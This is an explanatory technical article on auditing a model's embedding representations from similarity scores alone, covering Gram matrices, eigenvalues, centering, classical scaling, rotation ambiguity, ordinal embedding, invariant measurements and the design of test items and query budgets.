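# Auditing a Model's Learned Representations from Similarity Scores Alone

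## Embeddings, similarity scores and what an outside auditor can see

An embedding is the vector, or ordered list of numbers, that a model produces from an input such as a sentence, a photograph of a face or a product in a shop's catalogue. The list is usually long. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Vector embeddings*, the company's two current text models return 1,536 and 3,072 numbers per text. Training arranges these vectors so that related inputs are close together, which makes them useful for search, recommendation, clustering and identity checks. A model's embeddings together make up its representation.

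Many deployed systems compute embeddings and never release them. Rekognition, Amazon's face-matching service, finds the face in each of two images, crops and aligns it, converts it into a "face vector" and compares the two vectors. The customer receives a similarity score between 0 and 100, but not the vectors. A regulator, customer or researcher who wants to audit what the vectors encode has to choose inputs, collect similarity scores and infer the answer from them.

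### Inner products and cosines

The inner product (or dot product) of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), it is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Because the inner product grows with the lengths of the vectors, most systems divide it by both lengths. Here a and b each have length 5, the square root of 9 + 16, so the result is 24/(5×5) = 0.96, which is the cosine of the angle between them (about 16 degrees). The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Doubling a to (6, 8) doubles the inner product to 48 but leaves the cosine at 0.96.

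Dividing each vector by its own length first gives unit vectors, here (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), whose inner product is already their cosine. OpenAI does this to the embeddings it returns, including shortened ones, according to its *Embeddings FAQ*. An auditor therefore can't recover from the scores anything a model stored in the length of its vectors.

OpenAI's *Retrieval* compares the question "When did we go to the moon?" with three sentences. A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 shares no words with the question and gets a cosine of 0.65. One about Neil Armstrong gets 0.43, and one about eating a moon cake, which has the largest word overlap of the three, gets 0.28. A score is high or low only in comparison with other pairs from the same model, so 0.43 does not mean "43% similar".

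### The similarity matrix and its eigenvalues

An auditor's basic data is the similarity matrix, the table of scores between all pairs of test items, which are the inputs the auditor chooses to submit. When the scores are inner products, mathematicians also call it a Gram matrix. Adding a third item, c = (−0.8, 0.6), to the unit versions of a and b gives:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
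| b | 0.96 | 1 | −0.28 |
| c | 0 | −0.28 | 1 |

Much of what an auditor can learn from such a table comes from its eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix S is a list of weights v, one for each item and not all zero, such that Sv = λv for some number λ, called the eigenvalue. This table has eigenvalues 2, 1 and 0, and the eigenvectors for 2 are proportional to (0.96, 1, −0.28). In the first row, for example, 1×0.96 + 0.96×1 + 0×(−0.28) = 1.92, which is 2×0.96.

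Each eigenvalue of a matrix of inner products is the sum of the items' squared coordinates along one direction in the embedding space, and the first direction is chosen to make this sum as large as possible. In the example, the three items have coordinates 0.96, 1 and −0.28 along the first direction, and the squares add up to 2. Along the second direction the coordinates are 0.28, 0 and 0.96, and the squares add up to 1. Items a and b therefore account for nearly all of the first sum, and c for nearly all of the second. The third eigenvalue is zero because the points lie in a plane.

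The spectrum is the list of eigenvalues from largest to smallest. For unit vectors, the eigenvalues add up to the number of items, since each item contributes 1. The number of non-zero eigenvalues is at most the number of items or the number of entries in an embedding, whichever is smaller. Fifty test items can therefore reveal at most fifty directions of a model whose embeddings have 3,072 entries.

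None of the eigenvalues in the example is negative, because each one is a squared length. If an eigenvector's squared weights add up to 1, its eigenvalue is the squared length of the sum of the items' embeddings, each multiplied by its weight. A kernel is a similarity function that equals an inner product in some vector space, whether or not anyone knows the space, so a similarity matrix from a kernel never has negative eigenvalues. Many plausible-looking tables of scores do. Suppose a service scores a against b at 0.9, b against c at 0.9, and a against c at 0. A cosine of 0.9 is an angle of about 26 degrees, so a and c can be at most about 52 degrees apart, and their cosine must be at least 0.62. The smallest eigenvalue of that table is about −0.27. No set of vectors has those cosines, so something other than a plain cosine produced the scores.

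### Centering

The largest eigenvalue of a raw similarity matrix often reflects something dull. If a model places all English sentences on one side of its space, every pair of them gets a high score, and the first direction mostly records where the average embedding lies. Centering adjusts the similarity matrix as if someone had subtracted the average embedding from every embedding. The auditor does not need to know that average. With K for the similarity matrix of n items, the centered matrix is HKH, where

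H = I − 11′/n.

Here I is the identity matrix, 1 is a column of n ones and 1′ is the same column written as a row, so 11′/n is an n-by-n matrix with every entry equal to 1/n. The formula subtracts from each score the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then adds back the mean of all the scores.

Two items with embeddings (3, 0) and (1, 0) illustrate double centering. Their inner products are 9 and 1 on the diagonal and 3 off it, so the row means are 6 and 2 and the overall mean is 4. Subtracting each entry's row and column means and adding back the overall mean gives 9 − 6 − 6 + 4 = 1 for the top-left entry, 3 − 6 − 2 + 4 = −1 for the off-diagonal entries, and 1 − 2 − 2 + 4 = 1 for the last. These are the inner products of (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the original points minus their average, (2, 0). UC San Diego's lecture slides *Embeddings of distance and similarity structure* use that pair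 as an exercise but start from a table D of squared distances, for which the formula is −½HDH, where H is the centering matrix. Centering reduces the eigenvalues of the inner-product matrix from 10 and 0 to 2 and 0, so the average embedding accounted for 8 of the original 10.

Centering a cosine matrix shifts the vectors after they have been divided by their lengths. The entries become inner products of shifted unit vectors, and those on the diagonal are generally no longer 1. In the three-item table above, the eigenvalues add up to 3 before centering and about 1.55 after.

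### What systems return

Few services return a full table of cosines. The simplest useful output is a score for two inputs that the auditor submits, as in Rekognition's CompareFaces operation. According to AWS's *Comparing faces in images*, the response by default gives scores only for faces that reach 80 and lists the rest as unmatched, with a position in the image but no score. An auditor who wants the whole matrix has to lower that threshold, because low scores reveal as much about the geometry as high ones. AWS's public description also gives no formula for computing a score from two face vectors, so a score of 80 may not mean a cosine of 0.8.

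A search service returns similarity scores between one query and the items in a stored collection. *ScoreShield* (Razeghi and Rahimi, 2026), a study of how to release scores privately, writes the query as q, the table whose rows are the stored embeddings as E, and the output list of scores as Eq. An auditor who can fill the collection with the test items can then use each item as a query, and each query returns one row of the similarity matrix. Otherwise, the auditor gets scores against records that someone else chose and that the auditor may not have seen.

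Search products also tend to do more than compare vectors. OpenAI's retrieval service splits long files into overlapping chunks and returns 10 results by default and at most 50. It can rewrite the query if the developer asks, and it can combine embedding similarity with keyword overlap, so the score is not always a plain cosine. Vector databases, which store embeddings for other companies' applications, give their direct customers more access. Pinecone's *Search with a vector* (2026) documents a call that returns the closest items with their scores, and the stored vectors if the caller requests them. An auditor of an application built on such a database sees only what the application passes on.

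Sometimes a data owner publishes the whole pairwise similarity matrix for a collection. Razeghi and Rahimi list de-duplication, clustering and bias auditing among the uses. They also point out that the scores can leak whether a particular record is in the collection. Their remedy is to add random noise, then adjust the noisy matrix so that a set of unit vectors could have produced it. An auditor who uses negative eigenvalues as a warning sign would miss this change, because the treated matrix has none and has ones on its diagonal, although its other entries are deliberately inaccurate.

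Image-text scores come from models that use one encoder for pictures and another for captions, and place both in a single space. CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, is the best-known example, and a typical use is searching a photo library by typing a description. The scores form a table with a row for each image and a column for each text. This table is not symmetric and has no diagonal of ones, so it has no spectrum in the sense above. The auditor also never sees how close the model puts two images to each other. The rows give indirect evidence of this, since two images with similar embeddings will get similar scores against every caption.

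Language models also produce inner products. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) splits a language model into a neural network that turns the text so far into a hidden vector, and an "unembedding" matrix that turns that vector into one number, a logit, for each token (word or word fragment) in the vocabulary. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the logit of token t as ⟨w_t, h⟩ + b_t, the inner product of the token's own vector w_t with the hidden vector h, plus a constant for that token. As *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) discusses, the logits therefore occupy a space with no more dimensions than the hidden vector, even when the vocabulary is huge.

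Services that expose any of this usually expose log probabilities. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* defines a log probability as the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to a token. Turning logits into log probabilities subtracts the same amount from every token's logit, so the difference between any two tokens stays the same. If one token has a log probability of −0.2 and another −1.7, their logits differ by 1.5. This difference equals the inner product of h with the difference between the two token vectors, plus a constant that does not depend on the prompt.

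Outside access to log probabilities has been shrinking. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* still documents an option to return up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, with a warning that support varies by model. Microsoft's July 2025 list for the OpenAI models it hosts shows log probabilities as unsupported for reasoning models. A 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message to the same effect. On Google's forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, one user complains that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return none, although the older 2.5 Flash does. Forum posts are weak evidence about any particular model, but these are consistent with Microsoft's list, so an auditor can't count on getting logits from a current flagship chatbot.

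The least informative output is a bare ranking. A "more like this" panel in a shop or news site typically shows items in order without numbers, and the sample recommender in OpenAI's embedding guide does the same. A ranking amounts to a set of comparisons of the form "x is closer to y than to z". In the three-item table, a ranks above c in similarity to b, and it would still do so if the cosine of a and b were 0.3 instead of 0.96. An auditor therefore can't read eigenvalues directly from a ranking, though methods exist for fitting vectors to large numbers of such comparisons.

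### Score access among other kinds of access

With score access, an auditor can submit inputs and read similarity scores but cannot see embeddings, activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs) or weights. This falls between two more familiar levels of access. With text-only access, which chatbot testers usually have, the auditor sends prompts and reads replies, and so observes only how the model uses what it encodes. With full access, the auditor has the weights, can look at every layer, and can train a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression that learns to read a property from the embeddings. Researchers have tested how much audits lose at each step down from full access.

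Some services fall between score access and full access. OpenAI's embedding models return vectors while their weights stay private, so an auditor would need scores only to check the method. Auditing from scores matters more for systems like Rekognition, which return scores but not vectors.

### What an auditor might ask

Some auditors will want to know how rich the representation is, meaning how many separate directions it uses to tell inputs apart. OpenAI's guide describes its embeddings as "very rich and information dense" and reports that compressing them by even 10% with standard methods generally worsens results on specific tasks. It also reports that the larger model's embedding, cut from 3,072 numbers to 256, still outperforms an older model's 1,536-number embedding on a standard benchmark. Both can be true because OpenAI trained the newer model so that its embeddings could be shortened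 this way. How many numbers a vector has is therefore a poor guide to what it contains.

Others will care about a single attribute, such as skin tone. AWS designed Rekognition's score to be high for images of the same person whatever the lighting, pose or makeup. The company also cites a test by iBeta, an accredited laboratory, on six groups defined by skin tone and gender. At a similarity threshold of 95, the service correctly accepted at least 99.97185% of matching pairs in every group. This is good evidence that it recognises people about equally well across those groups in sharp, well-lit photographs. The result doesn't show whether the face vectors encode skin tone or gender, because a system can match every group accurately and still place the groups in different regions of its embedding space.

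Similarity scores can help an auditor assess what a linear readout could recover from a model's embeddings. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) derives the best linear readout of a property from a set of embeddings. With the paper's simplest penalty on large weights, the readout's predictions equal the centered similarity matrix times the vector of the property's values, up to a constant factor. An auditor with reliable inner products can therefore compute these predictions without seeing the embeddings.

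AWS warns that changes to the service may alter its outputs and advises customers to retest periodically. An auditor can do this by collecting the similarity matrix for a fixed set of test items on two dates and comparing the two. A difference larger than the service's ordinary noise means that something changed, but it could be the cropping step or the scale of the score rather than the model that produces the embeddings. Identical matrices don't prove that the model is unchanged, because applying the same rotation to every embedding leaves all the scores the same.

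## What a table of similarities determines and what it leaves open

Only rotations and reflections of the whole set of embeddings leave all the inner products unchanged. An auditor with a complete table of inner products can therefore reconstruct the arrangement of the test items, apart from its orientation.

### The rotation theorem

Let X be the matrix whose columns are the embeddings of n test items. The table of inner products is X′X, where X′ is X with its rows and columns swapped. Rotating or reflecting the embeddings means multiplying them by an orthogonal matrix, a square matrix Q for which Q′Q = I. *Euclidean Distance Matrices* (Dokmanić, Parhizkar and colleagues, 2015) gives a one-line proof of the half of the theorem that says this leaves the table unchanged: (QX)′(QX) = X′Q′QX = X′X.

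The other half of the proof constructs a rotation or reflection that carries one set of embeddings, x₁ to xₙ, to another, y₁ to yₙ, when both sets have the same table G.

1. Choose any weights c₁ to cₙ. The squared length of c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ is the sum of cᵢcⱼGᵢⱼ over all pairs of items. It depends only on the table, so c₁y₁ + … + cₙyₙ has the same length.
2. Send each weighted sum of the x's to the sum of the y's with the same weights. Two sets of weights might give the same point among the x's. Their difference then gives a vector of length zero, so by step 1 it also gives a vector of length zero among the y's, and the two sets of weights agree there too.
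3. This map is linear and preserves lengths. It also preserves inner products, because the inner product of u and v is half of |u + v|² − |u|² − |v|².
4. So far the map covers only the directions that the test items span. Equally many directions are left over on each side, and any rotation can match them up. The result is an orthogonal Q with yᵢ = Qxᵢ for every item.

The argument works even when one model's vectors have fewer numbers than the other's, because the shorter vectors can be padded with zeros. Two models with 256 and 3,072 numbers per embedding can therefore produce identical tables. Step 4 also shows that the table does not constrain directions that none of the test items use.

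### Rebuilding the points from the eigenvectors

Classical multidimensional scaling, which Warren Torgerson introduced in psychometrics in 1952, turns the table back into points. The auditor computes the eigenvalues and unit-length eigenvectors of G, then multiplies each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue to get every item's coordinate along one axis. This works because G is the sum of λuu′ over its eigenvalues λ and eigenvectors u. Its entry for items i and j is therefore the sum of the products of their coordinates, which is the inner product of the two rebuilt points.

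Take three unit vectors a, b and c at 0, 60 and 120 degrees in a plane. Their cosines are:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| b | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| c | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The similarity table for unit vectors a, b and c at 0, 60 and 120 degrees has eigenvalues 1.5, 1.5 and 0. The eigenvector for 0 is proportional to (1, −1, 1), because a − b + c = 0. For the eigenvalue 1.5, one valid pair of eigenvectors is (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, −2)/√6. Multiplying these by √1.5 gives the first and second coordinates of the reconstructed points, which are a = (0.87, 0.5), b = (0.87, −0.5) and c = (0, −1), at 30, −30 and −90 degrees. Neighbours are still 60 degrees apart, but the order from a to c now runs clockwise, so the reconstruction is a mirror image of the original, turned by 30 degrees.

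Another valid pair of eigenvectors, proportional to (1, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, 1, 1), gives back the original points exactly. When two eigenvalues are equal, any pair of perpendicular axes in the plane spanned by their eigenvectors fits equally well, and the software determines which pair the auditor gets.

Unequal eigenvalues fix the axes up to sign, but those axes depend on the test set as well as the model. If the auditor adds a fourth item whose embedding equals b, the non-zero eigenvalues become 2.5 and 1.5 and the first axis points along b. If its embedding equals a instead, the eigenvalues are the same but the first axis points along a, even though the model has not changed.

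The number of non-zero eigenvalues, or rank, is the number of dimensions that the items span. It is 2 here, whether the model's embeddings have 2 entries or 2,000. Real scores contain rounding and noise, so the remaining eigenvalues are seldom exactly zero. Classical scaling therefore keeps only the d largest, and the auditor has to choose d.

Dokmanić and colleagues illustrate how much error classical scaling tolerates with a table of train times between five Swiss cities, such as 33 minutes from Lausanne to Geneva and 128 from Lausanne to Zürich. Train times are a poor substitute for distances because trains differ in speed and lines bend around lakes and mountains. Classical scaling still put the cities close to their places on the real map, once the researchers had rotated and rescaled the result. Aligning the result with the map requires anchors, which are points with known coordinates.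 The standard procedure, orthogonal Procrustes analysis, finds the rotation or reflection that brings the rebuilt anchors closest to their known positions and applies it to all the other points. An auditor with only scores has no anchors and can pick any orientation.

### Locating one unknown embedding

If the auditor already knows some embeddings, similarity scores against them can determine an unknown embedding completely, including its orientation. Suppose the auditor knows a = (1, 0) and b ≈ (0.5, 0.87), and an unknown unit vector has cosine −0.5 with a and 0.5 with b. The first score fixes the first coordinate at −0.5. The second then requires 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.87y ≈ 0.5, so y ≈ 0.87 and the unknown vector is approximately (−0.5, 0.87).

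Distances work almost as well. Each distance puts the unknown point on a circle around a known point, and two such circles cross at no more than two points. Only c and (1, 1.73) are at distance √3 from a and 1 from b. The second point has length 2, so we can rule it out if we know that the embedding has length 1.

Tan and Zhou (2019), in *Do Not Return Similarity*, worked out the general case for face-recognition models. In n dimensions, each distance puts the unknown embedding on a sphere, and n distances to linearly independent known embeddings leave at most two candidates. With cosines, the problem is a set of n linear equations with one solution. In practice they needed fewer than n because the embeddings lay close to a low-dimensional subspace. For 400 face embeddings of 128 numbers each from the FaceNet model, 33 dimensions reproduced the embeddings with an error below 0.1, on a scale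 where two different people are typically more than 1.2 apart. About 53 distances were enough to recover an embedding to within 0.1. For a version with 512 numbers per embedding, 39 distances brought the average error below 0.063. These models are old, but the geometry applies to any system whose embeddings have the same low-dimensional structure.

An auditor without known embeddings can use the same equations in the frame that classical scaling builds. Once the reference items are in place, scores against d well-chosen ones are enough to locate a new item in the same d-dimensional space. If the new item is a unit vector, the length of the recovered part shows whether the item lies entirely in that space. For example, if the recovered part has length 0.8, the rest has length 0.6 (since 0.64 + 0.36 = 1) and points in directions that no reference item uses.

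### What weaker outputs lose

A table of distances doesn't determine where the origin is, because shifting every embedding by the same vector leaves the distances unchanged. This hardly matters for unit vectors, because the squared distance between two of them is 2 minus twice their cosine, so either table can be computed from the other.

Cosines discard vector lengths, which can greatly affect the spectrum of the inner-product table. In the three-vector example, tripling the length of b changes that table's non-zero eigenvalues from 1.5 and 1.5 to 9.5 and 1.5 but leaves the cosine table's eigenvalues unchanged.

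An unknown rescaling of the scores loses more information, and how much more depends on the type of rescaling. If a service adds an unknown constant to every squared distance, the auditor can often work out the constant. *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding* (Jain, Jamieson and Nowak, 2016) proves that the differences between squared distances determine the distances whenever n items lie in d dimensions and n is greater than d + 2.

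For example, four points at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line have squared distances of 1, 4 and 9, which average 10/3 over the six pairs. Subtracting that average from every off-diagonal entry in the table of squared distances leaves only information about the differences between those entries. The resulting table has eigenvalues 6, 10/3, −8/3 and −20/3. The second largest equals the subtracted average, as the theorem guarantees it always will.

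Adding a constant c to every squared distance is equivalent to moving each point a distance √(c/2) along a new axis of its own. A wrong constant therefore makes points that lie in a few dimensions appear to fill nearly as many dimensions as there are items, or produces a table that no set of points could have. If the items do fill that many dimensions, the table doesn't determine the right constant, which is why the theorem requires n to exceed d + 2.

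An unknown multiplier on the scores changes only the overall size of the arrangement. Unit vectors must lie on a sphere of radius 1, so for them the size can be recovered too, provided they don't all lie on one flat slice of that sphere.

If all the auditor knows is that higher scores mean greater similarity, they can rely only on the order of the scores. Vectors at 0, 50 and 100 degrees have cosines of 0.64, 0.64 and −0.17, which are in the same order as the cosines of vectors at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. But the non-zero eigenvalues of the cosine matrix are about 1.83 and 1.17 for the first set and 1.5 and 1.5 for the second. The auditor therefore can't draw any conclusion that depends on the two eigenvalues being equal.

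### When order alone is enough

The order of the similarity scores becomes much more informative as the number of items grows. Ordinal embedding is the task of finding points that agree with a set of comparisons. A ranked list for one query gives triplets ("a is closer to b than to c"). If all the scores are on the same increasing scale, even an unknown one, the auditor can compare any two of them, which also gives quadruplets ("a is closer to b than c is to d").

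*Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding* (Arias-Castro, 2015) proves that if the items' embeddings fill a bounded, connected, open region ever more densely, any set of points that respects all the triplets converges to the true arrangement, up to rotation, reflection, shift and overall size. For quadruplets, it also proves that the error is at most proportional to the greatest distance from any place in the region to the nearest item.

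The result for cosines is slightly stronger because every vector has length 1, which fixes the overall size. Coda and Arias-Castro (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling*, show that in three or more dimensions, rankings of cosines determine unit vectors up to rotation and reflection once the items fill any open patch of the sphere. On a circle, the patch has to contain a closed half-circle. Their counterexample halves every angle between 0 and 180 degrees, which moves vectors at 0, 60 and 120 degrees to 0, 30 and 60 without reversing any comparison. They also point out that with finitely many items the solutions always form an open set, so each point can move slightly without changing the rankings.

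These theorems offer less assurance in high dimensions because halving the largest gap in a d-dimensional region takes about 2^d times as many items, or about a thousand times as many when d is 10. Arias-Castro notes that his analysis treats d as fixed and implicitly small. An auditor can hope to use rankings when the test items vary along a few directions, but not to map the whole embedding space of a model with thousands of dimensions.

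*Convergence rates for ordinal embedding* (2019) separates two questions: how precisely the full set of triplets fixes the points, and how many triplets are enough to predict the rest. The answer to the first depends on the density of the points. For the second, Jain and colleagues cite earlier work showing that learning an embedding of n points in d dimensions takes at least 2dn log n comparisons. For 64 items in two dimensions, that is a little over a thousand, or around 1% of the 124,992 possible triplets. For triplets drawn at random with noisy answers, their own upper bound on the error in predicting new answers scales with the square root of the ratio of dn log n to the number of triplets, so quadrupling the triplets halves the bound.

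Jain and colleagues also prove that the estimated points converge to the true ones, but only if the auditor knows the link function, the rule that connects the chance of each answer to the difference between the two squared distances. Noise helps because the split in the answers shows how close the two distances are. A comparison that comes out 51 to 49 involves more nearly equal distances than one that comes out 99 to 1. The slope of the link function appears squared in the denominator of their bound, so the bound gives no guarantee for a service that returns the same ranking every time. The auditor then has to rely on the density theorems.

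Ranked lists are practical because n queries return every triplet if each list includes all n items. But when comparisons cover only each item's K nearest neighbours, Arias-Castro's proof requires K to grow faster than √(n log n), even with quadruplets among the neighbours. For 1,000 items that quantity is about 83, so a panel of ten recommendations is well below what the proof requires. He doesn't show that fewer neighbours are insufficient.

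Other guarantees can be too loose to use for planning. *Optimal Sample Complexity of Contrastive Learning* (2023) cites a proof that a number of adaptive, noisy triplet queries proportional to d⁸n log n is enough to recover a d-dimensional embedding of n items to within a constant error. With ten dimensions, the d⁸ factor is 100 million.

Finding points that fit the comparisons is also computationally hard. *Revealing the Basis* (2018) reports that optimizers often struggle to reach the best solution even with perfectly consistent comparisons and the correct dimension. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, it is hard to distinguish a set of triplets that some embedding satisfies almost completely from one where no embedding satisfies much more than the half that guessing achieves. The comparisons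 a real model produces may not resemble these worst cases, but a poor fit is still weak evidence against a low-dimensional representation, because the optimizer may have missed a good solution.

A good fit can also mislead if the auditor allows too many dimensions. According to *Dimension-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Contrastive Embeddings for Triplets, Terminals & Top-k Nearest Neighbors* (2023), n − 1 dimensions are always enough to reproduce every triplet among n items exactly, and some sets of items need at least n/2. The upper limit is n − 1 because that many dimensions can hold n items at equal distances from each other, and slight changes to those distances can then produce the required order. The better test is whether points fitted in a few dimensions predict comparisons that the auditor held back. Jain and colleagues do this in their simulations, with 64 random points in 2 and 8 dimensions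 and 10,000 held-out triplets per trial.

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) applies these methods to language models. It collects models' judgments about which of two items is closer to a third, fits points to those judgments, and uses the dn log n rule to estimate how many it needs. The points describe how a model answers questions about similarity, but its internal vectors may be arranged differently.

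### Which measurements survive which changes

The losses above also determine which measurements an auditor can trust. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, sort common measurements by the largest family of transformations that leaves them unchanged. Their three main families are nested, so the transformations in the lower rows of this table also leave the measurements in the rows above them unchanged.

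| Family | Changes it allows | Measurements that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Affine maps | Any invertible linear map, including unequal stretching, plus a shift | Exact rank after centering; how far two subspaces overlap, counted in dimensions; canonical correlations between two models |
| Similarities | Rotation, reflection, shift and one overall rescaling | Effective dimension (the participation ratio); rank with a cut-off relative to the largest eigenvalue; angles between directions; nearest-neighbour agreement; linear centered kernel alignment, a normalized comparison of two similarity matrices |
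| Isometries | Rotation, reflection and shift | Distances; rank with an absolute cut-off; the distance left between two representations after the best rotation |

An auditor can make any measurement that is unaffected by changes that don't show in the output. Only isometries leave a table of distances unchanged, so the auditor can make the measurements in all three rows. If the distances are scaled by an unknown factor, the auditor can make only those in the first two.

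Two models can hold the same linearly readable information and still give an auditor quite different similarity scores. For example, doubling the first coordinate of the unit vectors at 0, 60 and 120 degrees changes the nonzero eigenvalues of their matrix of dot products from 1.5 and 1.5 to 6 and 1.5. The rank is still 2, but the effective dimension falls from 2 to about 1.5. A linear probe without a penalty on its weights reads any property equally well before and after the stretch, because its weights can adjust to compensate.

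Raw cosines between embeddings depend on where the origin is, so shifting every embedding by the same vector changes them but leaves distances unchanged. The second row includes angles because Yao and colleagues mean angles between directions, such as the difference between two embeddings, where the shift cancels out. Centering the similarity matrix removes the effect of a shift if the entries are inner products, but not if they are cosines.

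### Why individual feature directions stay open

Interpretability researchers often look beyond the overall arrangement of representations for individual directions that correspond to recognizable features, such as "text in French" or "smiling face". An auditor can't determine from inner products alone which way such a direction points in the model's own coordinates, because rotating all the representations changes the direction but not the inner products.

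Similarity scores leave the coordinates undetermined, but for many purposes this matters little, because the coordinates can be arbitrary even to someone with full access. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, rotates the hidden coordinates of language models and adjusts the neighbouring weights so that the models compute exactly the same function. He then applies parallel analysis, a method that counts significant dimensions by comparing the eigenvalues with those of data in which each coordinate has been shuffled separately. In one arm of the experiment, the eigenvalues were identical before and after the rotation, but the count changed for 1,141 of 1,200 texts. Measurements based on inner products stayed the same. The count depends on the coordinates in which the model happens to be written, and an auditor who has only scores can't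 mistake such a count for a property of the function the model computes.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, each multiplied by a coefficient. Yao and colleagues separate two ambiguities in what it finds. The first, described above, is that rotating the embeddings and the dictionary together leaves every coefficient and reconstruction error unchanged. The second is that mixing the dictionary directions and unmixing the coefficients to match gives the same reconstruction, and so the same inner products. This second ambiguity would remain even if the auditor had the embeddings. A penalty that favours sparse coefficients rules out most such mixtures, but the preference for sparsity comes from the analyst, not the scores.

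Even with that preference, the answer may not be unique. Suppose an analyst wants to rebuild a, b and c from the 60-degree example using two directions and as few non-zero coefficients as possible. Any two of the three vectors can serve as the directions, since b = a + c, c = b − a and a = b − c, and each choice takes four non-zero coefficients in total. All three dictionaries fit the similarity matrix equally well, so choosing between them requires a further assumption. Requiring non-negative coefficients, for instance, leaves only a and c. Karasan cites work on real sparse autoencoders that similarly found that their features need not form a unique or complete set.

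An auditor can still train a sparse autoencoder on the points that classical scaling reconstructs. Rotation doesn't affect the training objective, so the same coefficients fit the reconstructed points and the real embeddings equally well. With accurate inner products, the auditor can therefore learn which test items share a feature, and how strongly, as well as someone who trains the same autoencoder on the real embeddings of those items. However, the auditor knows the feature's direction only in the reconstructed coordinates, and would need some known embeddings to align these with the model's coordinates before using the direction to edit the model.

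## Choosing test items, spending the query budget and checking the scores

Everything an auditor reconstructs from similarity scores depends on which items they submitted and how accurate the scores are. A sound procedure has five steps:

1. State the claim the audit will test, precisely enough that the scores could contradict it.
2. Choose items that vary the property in question and hold everything else fixed.
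3. Choose which pairs to query.
4. Repeat some queries to measure the noise.
5. Check that some set of embeddings could have produced the scores.

### From a claim to a set of items

Suppose a recruitment service matches CVs to job adverts, and the company claims that its embeddings ignore an applicant's gender. "Ignore" is too vague to test, but an auditor can test whether swapping a typically female first name for a typically male one moves a CV's embedding further than changing the date format does. The date change is needed for comparison because a cosine similarity of 0.98 between two versions of a CV means little on its own.

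Each CV then appears in two versions that differ only in the name. If the auditor compared the CVs of real women with those of real men, differences in occupation, schooling and career breaks would also affect the scores. But the matched design tests only the effect of first names, so it could miss a model that ignores them and still responds to the name of a women's college.

The auditor also needs many pairs of names, because Emma and Jack differ in more than gender, for example in how often they appear in the model's training text. Submitting 1,000 CVs under those two names precisely measures the effect of replacing Emma with Jack, but it still tests only one pair of names.

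### Pairs and independent objects

Auditors often report an audit's size as a number of pairs, which can be misleading because some pairs may be redundant. *Interpolation Is Not Invariance* (Ahnouch and Elaachak, 2026) considers 32 versions of one object, which form 496 pairs. The difference between the embeddings of versions 1 and 3 is the sum of the differences between 1 and 2 and between 2 and 3, so the differences for 31 pairs that link all the versions determine the rest. In 1,000 simulated audits, 31 such pairs put exactly the same constraints on a linear readout as all 496 did.

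Similarity scores are partly redundant, because two cosines limit a third without determining it exactly. *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (Schubert, 2021) shows that if x and y have cosines s and t with a third vector, the cosine between x and y is within √((1 − s²)(1 − t²)) of s × t. Two versions of a CV that each score 0.99 with a third version must therefore score between 0.96 and 1 with each other. Querying that pair adds little, and querying many such pairs doesn't replace testing different CVs.

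With a fixed budget, testing more pairs per object means testing fewer objects. Ahnouch and Elaachak compare four designs with a budget of 480 pairs. Each object has four on-off alterations, and so 16 versions. For CVs, the alterations might be the name, the date format, the layout and British or American spelling.

| Pairs tested for each object | Pairs per object | Objects covered | Connectivity η | Average cosine between versions if the tested pairs average 0.99 |
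|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original against each single alteration | 4 | 120 | 0 | No guarantee |
| A loop through all 16 versions, one change at a time | 16 | 30 | 0.08 | At least 0.86 |
| All versions that differ by one alteration | 32 | 15 | 0.5 | At least 0.98 |
| All versions | 120 | 4 | 1.07 | 0.99 |

The connectivity η measures how well the tested pairs link the versions, and is zero if some versions are cut off from the rest. Ahnouch and Elaachak prove that the average squared difference in a linear readout between two randomly chosen versions is at most the average over the tested pairs, divided by η. Each coordinate of an embedding is a linear readout, so summing over the coordinates gives the same bound for squared distances. Converting the squared distances back to cosines gives the last column. That column doesn't account for sampling error, which is likely to be worst in the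 bottom row, since four CVs are weak evidence about CVs in general.

Ahnouch and Elaachak tried the four designs on small images of handwritten digits. They took a network trained to tell odd digits from even ones and used the 480 pairs to adjust its final linear readout so that its output would change less when an image was altered. With a mild adjustment, the output varied less on new images under the design that covered 15 images than under the one that covered 120, which never tests two alterations together. None of the adjusted readouts passed their combined test of lower variation and nearly unchanged accuracy. The experiment supports the accounting, but it used a linear readout with full access to the embeddings, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in an audit from scores.

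The same redundancy can make a validation test worthless. If an auditor leaves out one pair and predicts it from the others, the prediction may succeed only because the remaining pairs still link the same two versions. The auditor should hold out CVs with all their versions and calculate error bars by resampling CVs rather than pairs.

### Anchor items

A full similarity matrix for 10,000 items needs 49,995,000 scores. The Nyström method replaces most of them with calculation. The auditor picks a set of anchor items, scores every item against the anchors, and estimates the whole matrix as

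K̃ = C W⁻¹ C′.

C is the table of scores between all items and the anchors, and W is the part of C that contains the anchors' scores with each other.

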